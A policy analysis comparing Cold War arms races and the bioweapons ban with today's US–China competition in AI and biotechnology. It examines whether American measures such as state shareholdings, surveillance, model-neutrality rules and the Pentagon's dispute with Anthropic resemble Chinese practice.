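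| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Main forecast, 1959 | Air Force forecast, 1959 | Later estimate or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 |
| Mid-1964 | At least 350 | 880 | 205–235 |

Even 10 was probably too high an estimate for 1961. According to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian, the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers at one site. The missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so they were waiting for a better one.

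The analysts of 1959 had few photographs of Soviet territory, so they based their forecast partly on how many missiles they thought Soviet planners would need to attack American bases. That number depended on what they believed the Soviets wanted. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed that they wanted "decisive military superiority", and he forecast many more missiles than the other members of the board. The others saw no sign of a crash programme, but they also assumed that the Soviets wanted a large force soon. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their forecast was more accurate.

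The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that these estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, and blames the impression Soviet rocketry made from 1957 onward. The agency was judging its own work, but Sputnik would surely have alarmed Americans even without secret forecasts.

Americans first overestimated the danger from Soviet missiles and then underestimated it. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. His administration announced in October 1961 that the United States was ahead, but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country had ended up with a larger lead than it had planned or needed, because it had prepared for a Soviet build-up that didn't happen. McNamara had also suggested in 1965 that the Soviets had given up trying to match American numbers, but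 by 1967 they were building up their forces, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

The Soviets did pose a serious nuclear threat in 1961, mainly to American allies. They had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The forecasts were wrong about one important weapon, the long-range missile, and Soviet propaganda encouraged the error. Qian complains that Americans confuse China's ambitions in AI with its achievements, and Americans made the same mistake about Soviet rockets.

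### Limiting a defensive weapon

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union began work on interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Because interceptors only destroy other weapons, they sound like Jervis's ideal of a defence that frightens nobody. In 1967, when McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not.

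McNamara reasoned that each country relied on its ability to strike back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country wants to be able to hit its rival with 200 warheads after suffering a surprise attack. If the rival builds 100 interceptors, a cautious planner assumes that every one will work and asks for 100 more warheads that can survive the attack. The rival then sees a larger force aimed at it and wants more interceptors. Defences are also more frightening when their owner might strike first, because they then have to stop only the few missiles that survive that strike.

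In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no more than two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, while the United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of completing it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

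The treaty prevented a race to build defences, but the countries kept adding offensive weapons. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but let each missile carry several warheads, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the agreements, later wished he had thought harder about missiles with several warheads. Limiting something easy to count, such as launchers, can shift competition to something else, such as warheads.

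The Soviets also cheated, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The radar was too big to hide, unlike a biological weapons laboratory.

### Nixon's renunciation and Biopreparat

The ban on biological weapons is the case closest to biotechnology. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use germs or natural poisons to harm people, animals or crops. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Over the next few years, the United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

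Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were unpredictable and of little military use, and that a superpower had no interest in making them look attractive to poorer countries. Nixon also had a more powerful deterrent in nuclear weapons, and he told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would use them to answer a germ attack.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Countries that joined agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Trager (2022) explains in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that governments thought monitoring less essential because they considered biological weapons less effective than others they had. The later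 Chemical Weapons Convention does provide for monitoring, because chemical weapons are more useful on a battlefield.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and the whole programme, including military laboratories, about 60,000. The programme's scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and altered some germs to resist antibiotics. According to Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?* (2025), the Soviet programme lasted more than six decades, while most countries' programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon.

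American intelligence missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the size of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Cross and Carus recall that a former head of the National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

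There is no sign that Nixon's restraint deprived the United States of anything it needed. The Soviets never used their biological weapons against it, and fear of nuclear retaliation still gave them a strong reason not to. Protecting people from Soviet anthrax would have required vaccines, antibiotics and early warning, not an American stock of anthrax. The Soviet programme most directly harmed the residents of Sverdlovsk. But the favourable outcome for the United States depended on peace. In a major war, the Soviets might have used a weapon that the Americans did not know about and had prepared too little for.

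American restraint also failed to reassure Moscow. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret, and that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991, more than 20 years after the United States had renounced the weapons. As in the problem Butterfield described, neither government could see into the other's mind, but here the Soviet Union was also cheating. Inspection could have exposed Biopreparat and shown Soviet scientists that the American programme had ended.

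Scholars disagree about whether the convention did much good. Trager thinks it probably reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs a great deal despite the Soviet violation, partly because scientists can't openly admit to working on them. Cross and Carus give most of the credit to the weapons' lack of military usefulness, which also makes a ban easy for governments to sign. By their count, the number of active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the convention came into force, which suggests that the ban didn't work quickly. It may still have discouraged new programmes, even if it did little to stop existing ones.

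### Could new science start a biological arms race?

Some analysts fear that advances in biology and AI will make biological weapons easier to build and more effective, so that countries will start programmes because they suspect others have. Cross and Carus consider such a race highly unlikely. About two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, and only Japan used the weapons on a large scale, in China during the Second World War. The American government says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, that Iran still intends to do research for one, and that some Chinese activities raise concerns.

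Cross and Carus also argue that biological weapons are poorly suited to an arms race. Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships, but governments hide biological programmes and often plan to produce the weapons only when they need them, so a country cannot tell whether it has matched its rival. Secret weapons also bring no prestige and deter nobody. The COVID-19 pandemic reminded governments that a contagious disease would probably spread back to the country that released it. Cross and Carus worry more about assassinations, sabotage and attacks on crops.

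Cross and Carus give new technology a small part in explaining why countries start biological weapons programmes. Influential scientists and government departments launched several past programmes with only vague ideas about what the weapons were for. A country that used AI to help design a germ would still need facilities, experienced staff and repeated real-world tests. Cross and Carus call AI's effect on the danger untested and unproven, although the evidence they had in 2025 concerned much weaker models than today's.

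Their case against a race between governments is persuasive for past weapons, but it has two weak points. They say the number of suspected programmes is at an all-time low, but also that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small ones. If the United States could misjudge a programme with tens of thousands of staff, a low count is only modest evidence that few programmes exist. They also rely mostly on the argument that the weapons aren't useful, which technology could change. A germ that its makers could aim at particular targets, or protect their own population against, would be more tempting than anthrax was in 1969.

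History also suggests that a country may start a weapons programme because it fears a rival programme that doesn't exist. The Allies built their wartime biological programmes partly so they could retaliate against Germany, whose capabilities they overestimated, as they had its progress towards an atomic bomb. Cross and Carus accept this but doubt that fear was the main cause, because American scientific advisers were already keen on a programme and poor intelligence gave them a justification.

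### How closely does AI resemble nuclear weapons?

AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous harm. Hatz argues that comparing them can be useful even where they differ, because the comparison provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history. But by this standard, even a nuclear policy that could not work for AI provides a lesson, so the comparison would almost always count as useful. It is more useful for raising questions about AI than for answering them, and four differences between the technologies affect the answers.

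Governments can count missiles and submarines from space, which is how the United States discovered that the missile gap was false. An AI model is a computer file, and inspectors would learn little about what a country's models can do by counting them. Some researchers think inspectors could count chips instead. Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz reviews, argues that checking an AI treaty might then become no harder than checking some nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material.

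Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Truman could decide alone whether the United States would try to build a hydrogen bomb, but a president who wanted to hold back a kind of AI would have to restrain several rival companies, probably with a new law. Oppenheimer's committee had no product to sell, while many people who now advise governments on AI would profit from a decision to go faster.

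Nuclear bombs need fissionable material, which is scarce and hard to make. Spies could give Stalin a design, but he still needed mines, reactors and large factories. Someone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it in hours and run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Some companies even let anyone download their most powerful models, which has no parallel in nuclear history. Controls on chips therefore resemble controls on uranium as a way to slow the training of new models, but much less as a way to stop existing models from spreading.

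The most important difference between nuclear technology and AI for Bellafiore's argument is how countries use them. A nuclear weapon can deter an attack while it sits in a silo, and most citizens never come near one. Civilian nuclear technology has also stayed fairly small. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), notes that the world has about 12,300 warheads but only 436 working reactors, which supply about 4 per cent of its energy. AI brings most of its benefits when people use it at work, at school and at home, and many of the harms Bellafiore fears arise there too. The nuclear competition did its harm mainly through secrecy, radioactive fallout, cost and the risk of war, so it provides little evidence about what happens to a society that adopts a rival's everyday technology.

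Deterrence also gives countries a possible point at which to stop building weapons. Once a country is sure it can retaliate, more warheads add little to its safety, although both superpowers built far more than they needed for this. There is no similar level at which a country has enough AI in its factories and hospitals, so officials who want "the larger, the better" lead have no technical threshold for stopping.

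### How each side uses the history

The best evidence for competing is Stalin's bomb projects and Biopreparat. The Soviet Union, a hostile dictatorship, pursued these weapons whatever the United States did, and it broke its promise not to make biological weapons, which nobody could check. This justifies distrust of unverified pledges and is a strong argument for defensive research. It is much weaker evidence that the United States must have every weapon its rival has. Nuclear deterrence protected the United States without biological weapons, and would probably have protected it for a few years without the hydrogen bomb.

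The United States gained little from being the first country with nuclear weapons. While it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. This does not prove that a lead is worthless, because the Americans had few bombs at first and did not want to use them. But it is a poor precedent for the belief that whoever first reaches AGI will gain a permanent advantage. For that belief to be true, an AI lead would have to differ from the nuclear one, perhaps by helping the leader get further ahead.

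The three cases that people who favour restraint prefer to cite do not show that a country can safely give up a valuable technology on trust. The missile gap does show that fear can make a country overestimate an adversary's weapons. But Nixon's advisers thought the biological weapons he gave up were nearly useless, and most governments do not think that about AI. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal and their satellites could detect most cheating.

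Ferguson draws on the Cold War to argue for an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China. He writes that the Soviets weren't ready to limit their strategic weapons until they had caught up, but that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind and could fear an American attack. He may be right, but the Soviet Union was also behind and afraid in 1946, and it refused inspections partly because they would have shown how weak it was. China could likewise refuse inspections to hide its shortage of chips, and it would have even more reason to refuse if the agreement froze the American lead.

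## Has competition in AI made the United States more like China?

Bellafiore predicts that keeping up with China will make the United States more like it. The past several years provide some evidence on this, because the United States has competed openly with China in AI and American government has changed a good deal.

A change supports Bellafiore's argument only if it brings American practice closer to Chinese practice, and if the competition caused it or officials used the competition to justify it.

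The second condition is harder to check. Officials who cite China may mean it, or may be using it to justify something they already planned to do. It helps to know what they wrote at the time, whether China acted first, and whether another motive would have been enough on its own. A link to competition is strong if officials acted mainly because of a foreign rival, moderate if they cited rivals alongside other motives, and weak if other motives explain the change well.

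### Government shareholdings

The Chinese state owns the country's largest banks and telephone companies and invests in many private firms. Even a tiny holding can give it influence. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. In 2026, according to The Wire China, a state AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money before.

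Until 2025 the American government rarely owned shares in companies except in emergencies such as the 2008 financial crisis. It now owns shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms. It often obtained them in exchange for federal money that had originally come without that condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of Intel. In 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, in return for shares. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the government's stake in GlobalFoundries would be 1 per cent.

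The link between competition with China and government ownership of American companies is clearest in mining. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors and missiles, and it restricted exports of several of them in April 2025. Three months later the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States.

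The link to competition with China is weaker for chips. Congress had subsidised Intel's factories partly to compete with China, but the government didn't need to own part of Intel to do that. Axios attributes Trump's interest in such deals to a desire for profit, and Trump said of the Intel stake that he should be a stockbroker.

Talks about the government owning part of the AI laboratories have even less to do with China. Sam Altman proposed that each leading American developer give 5 per cent of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's 5 per cent would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation, according to Tom's Hardware. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 per cent, and Trump said that he and Sanders were not so far apart on economics. Anthropic was reportedly not involved in the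 talks, according to TechSpot. In July the talks were still very preliminary, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress.

Owning part of a laboratory would still change the government's position. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to hold back an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. The proposal surfaced days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6, so this was a practical problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp of Palantir warned other executives that supporters of nationalising the laboratories had momentum. David Sacks also warned against nationalisation, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

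So far the resemblance to China is limited, because the American government has gained little control over the AI and chip companies. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The nearest American counterpart to the ByteDance arrangement had little to do with AI. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in 2025, the government got a special share that lets the president veto some decisions, such as moving production abroad.

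### Surveillance

In Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, the Chinese authorities use phone apps, biometric records and AI to pick out people they consider untrustworthy, and have detained many of them. Human Rights Watch, which has documented this system, says the Communist Party can watch people almost without limit because it controls the police, laws, courts, prosecutors and press.

American surveillance has expanded too. In March 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another. The Internal Revenue Service then agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) paid Palantir about $30 million for a system that combines records to help find people to deport. ICE officers also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that checks a person's face against government photographs.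 The State Department began using AI to examine foreign students' social media posts.

These changes bring American practice closer to China's. Human Rights Watch lists fragmentation as one difference between American and Chinese surveillance, since no single American agency could see everything. Merging databases removes some of that protection, even if every agency collected its own records lawfully.

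But the link to competition is weak. Trump's order gave stopping waste and fraud as the reason for sharing records, and most of the new tools serve immigration enforcement. Neither aim depends on what China does. Police in many countries were also using facial recognition well before ChatGPT, though rivalry arguably speeds up AI in general and so makes surveillance cheaper.

China has also copied the West. According to Human Rights Watch, Britain pioneered "intelligence-led policing", in which data analysis guides police work, and this helped inspire China's move towards more intrusive methods. The Chinese government has presented its repression of Uyghurs as part of the global war on terror, a framework it took from the United States. Landasoft, a company that supplies police in Xinjiang, has said it wants to become the "Palantir of China". A resemblance between American and Chinese policing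 therefore doesn't show that Americans have copied China, since both countries may be developing methods that began in the West.

Large-scale American surveillance is also older than the AI competition. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed how much data the NSA was collecting, and the main powers behind its bulk collection did not lapse until 2020.

Human Rights Watch thinks the United States and China differ more in their legal and political systems than in how they use particular technologies. American courts and legislatures can still restrict surveillance. In November 2025 a federal judge stopped the IRS from sharing addresses, though the case continued. Maine bans most government use of facial recognition, and Montana requires police to get a warrant for many facial recognition searches. But state laws like these do not bind federal immigration officers. Human Rights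 Watch also warns that wider surveillance and weaker democratic protections can reinforce each other.

It also suggests that the United States could learn from China about data privacy. China's Personal Information Protection Law limits how companies collect and use personal data, though it does not limit the police. The United States has no comparable federal law, and American companies have argued that one would stifle innovation. Such a law would give Americans more privacy and make the United States slightly more like China.

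### Political rules for AI models

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that might undermine the state. Under official guidance from 2024, developers should keep at least 500 test questions that a model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The guidance also limits how often models may refuse acceptable questions, because a chatbot that avoided every sensitive subject would be of little use.

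In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of what to keep out. One of the complaints behind the order was that an image generator had changed the race or sex of historical figures. The Pentagon adopted a similar rule in January 2026. Its strategy bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" (Defense One, 2026).

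Both governments now judge models by political criteria, which is new for the United States. A Chinese company that fails the test cannot offer its chatbot to the public, but an American company that fails loses government customers and can still sell the same model to everyone else. Trump's order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. The order's neutrality requirement differs sharply from censorship, because companies can meet it partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

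The American rule could still affect what the public reads. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone. Neutrality is also hard to define. Officials who call only their opponents' ideas biased are likely to overlook their own biases, and a company unsure what they will object to has reason to be cautious.

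Competition with China explains only part of this. The administration released the order on the same day as its AI Action Plan, which calls for officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But the order mainly targeted DEI, an American political movement that Trump had campaigned against, so the administration had reason to keep it out of government software even without a Chinese rival.

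### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services when asked, and a company that refuses has no independent court to protect it. In the United States, the closest test of whether the government can command an AI company is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

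That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reports these facts, most of them as undisputed.

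The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a good case that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception. A commander could hardly rely on that arrangement in combat. But the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses does not prove that it planned to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out.

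On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The California court noted that these threats were contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

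Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

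Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its software was weak. The company could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

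The government won the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The results differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

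Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would let a secretary make any contractor choose between obeying and being officially labeled a security threat. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Trump nominated the two judges in the majority and George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson.

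The majority saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's motives were noble, but held that they did not matter legally. The two courts disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that it had retaliated for speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because contract talks had failed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls these findings inconsistent and warns that the ruling could expose other contractors. A logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might also count as a risk.

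Both decisions still stood in November 2026. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the appeals ruling does not bar other agencies from using it, or contractors from using it elsewhere. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

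The government refused Anthropic's terms, as any customer can. But it also threatened to compel the company and then tried to cut it off from every firm that works with the military, which was much closer to how Beijing treats entrepreneurs who displease it. The main difference is that Anthropic then sued the government, won one of its two cases, and went on criticising official policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Bellafiore works, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

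Competition helped to justify the original demand but does much less to explain the punishment. Hegseth required "any lawful use" terms in a January 2026 strategy for AI "dominance", and warned at its launch that no adversary must be able to exploit the technology (ANI, *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit*, 2026). But he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, so the military could have had unrestricted AI without blacklisting the company. A group that included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

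### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the US government reportedly tried to influence what AI companies study. OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and reported them to the government. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend this research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to confine the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency.

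China goes further than the United States. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their software to the government within two days, and researchers have faced limits on publishing what they find. The NSA's request, by contrast, was not a legal order, and the companies that received it did not announce a pause. They said on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

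Foreign rivals clearly matter here. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. But the same fear supports opposite policies, since it gave the agency reason to keep the discoveries from China and the companies cited adversaries as a reason to continue. The NSA's interest also predates the AI competition. Around 1980, it persuaded many American academics to submit their cryptography papers for voluntary review before publication. A temporary limit on research that could expose everyone's bank details is easier to defend than a ban on criticism, whichever government asks for it.

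### Where competition has made the two countries less alike

Competition has made US AI regulation less like China's, because Washington removed rules to speed up development. This looser approach may cause harm of its own.

American voters also have a say that Chinese citizens lack, and in November 2026 some of them elected opponents of data centres. But elections give less protection to the foreign students and immigrants whom the new surveillance mostly targets, because they cannot vote.

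The best evidence for Bellafiore's prediction would be a change that closely resembles Chinese practice and that officials made mainly to compete with China. Government shares in mining companies come closest, but they barely reduce anyone's freedom. Surveillance and the treatment of Anthropic are more worrying, but domestic politics explains much of both. An agreement with China to slow down AI would therefore leave most of the merged databases in place.

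| Area | Direction of change | Link to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares in mining companies | Towards China, with limited control | Strong |
| Government shares in chip and quantum companies | Towards China, with limited control | Moderate |
| Proposed shares in AI laboratories | Possibly towards China, but only in talks by July 2026 | Weak |
| Merged databases and facial recognition | Towards China, though courts and some states set limits | Weak |
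| Political rules for models | Slightly towards China, for government purchases only | Weak to moderate |
| Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses of Claude | Towards China | Moderate |
| Punishment of Anthropic | Towards China, partly reversed in court | Weak |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Slightly towards China, but not a legal order | Moderate to strong |
| Federal regulation of AI | Away from China | Strong |

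## What would matching China in biotechnology involve?

Bellafiore's argument covers biotechnology as well as AI. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created and whose members include senators and representatives, made the case for moving fast in biotechnology. It concluded that China was rising quickly towards dominance, said the United States had three years to act, and warned that a country that fell behind might never catch up. Most of what the commission recommends would not make the United States more like China in any worrying way. The harder cases are genetic data, embryo selection and editing, and the enhancement of soldiers.

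### Speeding up America and slowing China

The commission wants the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract private investment. To speed up American companies, it proposes a coordinating office in the White House, simpler rules for familiar products, an investment fund for startups, and shared plants where companies can test production. To slow China, it would block Chinese access to sensitive biological data, restrict American investment there, and stop many government suppliers from using certain Chinese firms.

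The commission says that trying to "out-China China" would fail, but some of its proposals resemble Chinese policy. Its startup fund, for example, is similar to China's government guidance funds, which mix public and private money and numbered about 1,800 in 2021. Both governments probably looked at the same science and drew similar conclusions. NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026) says that China is "running the NSCEB's playbook", but it also says that China has been building biological databases for ten years, so China can't have got that idea from a report published in 2025.

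China has also gained speed by adopting methods that Americans already used. Since 2018, drug trials there have been able to begin if the regulator raises no objection within a set period, according to NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025). American companies have worked under a similar rule, with a 30-day limit, for decades. The United States now wants to go faster too, and the National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy* describes a plan, announced in June 2026, to start more early trials at American hospitals. The main danger of competing this way is that regulators will check patients' safety less carefully, a risk that has little to do with becoming authoritarian.

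Congress has adopted many of the smaller proposals. NSCEB (2026) counted 26 provisions in law by August that reflected its recommendations at least in part. One orders the Pentagon to create a Biotechnology Management Office (Goodwin, 2025). But in June 2026 the national strategy, the startup fund and the proposed database existed only as bills. Congress had also provided $400 million in 2023 and 2024 for shared production plants, but none had opened.

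The most important law for slowing China is the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), it stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and stops contractors and grant recipients from using such equipment or services in federally funded work. The White House budget office must publish its first list of these companies by 18 December 2026. The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) estimates that the bans could begin as late as the second half of 2028, with exemptions for existing contracts until about 2033.

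The delay reflects how much American drug companies rely on Chinese contractors, above all WuXi AppTec, which researches and manufactures drugs for other firms. American companies estimate that they would need at least eight years to replace it. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on a list of Chinese military companies, which is one route to a BIOSECURE ban. A federal court blocked the listing in August, but customers had already cancelled contracts by then. The National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains that the Pentagon had cited a state aviation fund's 5.32 per cent stake in the company. That figure was actually the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi AppTec, and the fund owned only about 0.001 per cent of the company. The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from its list in November, but the budget office could still name it on other grounds.

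### Is China ahead?

In February 2026, NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* stated that the United States "is losing" the biotechnology race. Senator Todd Young, the commission's chair, said in another NSCEB statement that the country was starting to fall behind. The evidence better supports Young's milder claim.

The table draws on several sources. Testimony published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Chinese Communist Party, counts clinical trials, which test treatments on people. The think tank ITIF's *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) compares innovative trials, patents and sales. GaBI Online's *China now accounts for 20% of global drug development* (2026) covers drugs at every stage of development, and BioSpace's *China’s licensing deals soar as US biotechs enjoy a bumper M&A year* (2026) covers business deals. The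 figures on synthetic biology, the redesign of living things to do new jobs, come from NSCEB's *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America’s Future?*

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials, 2025 | About 7,700 | About 6,200 | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| Most-cited papers in synthetic biology, 2023 | 60% | 7% | NSCEB |
| Value of drug licensing deals, 2026 | 58% | 26% | BioSpace |
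| Trials of the most innovative drugs, 2025 | 30% | 33% | ITIF |
| Drugs in development | 20% | 40% | GaBI Online |
| International patent publications in biotechnology and drugs, 2025 | 4,595 | 7,431 | ITIF |
| Global drug sales, 2023 | 7.5% | 53% | ITIF |

China leads in the number of trials and in heavily cited research, while the United States leads in patents and sales. China's share of company-sponsored trials rose from 8.3 per cent in 2018 to 22.5 per cent in 2025, while North America's fell from 26 to 19.5 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean biotech companies turn to China as country becomes drug development hub*. Citations are probably a better guide to a country's future position than to its present one. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, which also counts heavily cited papers, treats them as a measure of research effort, not of current technology.

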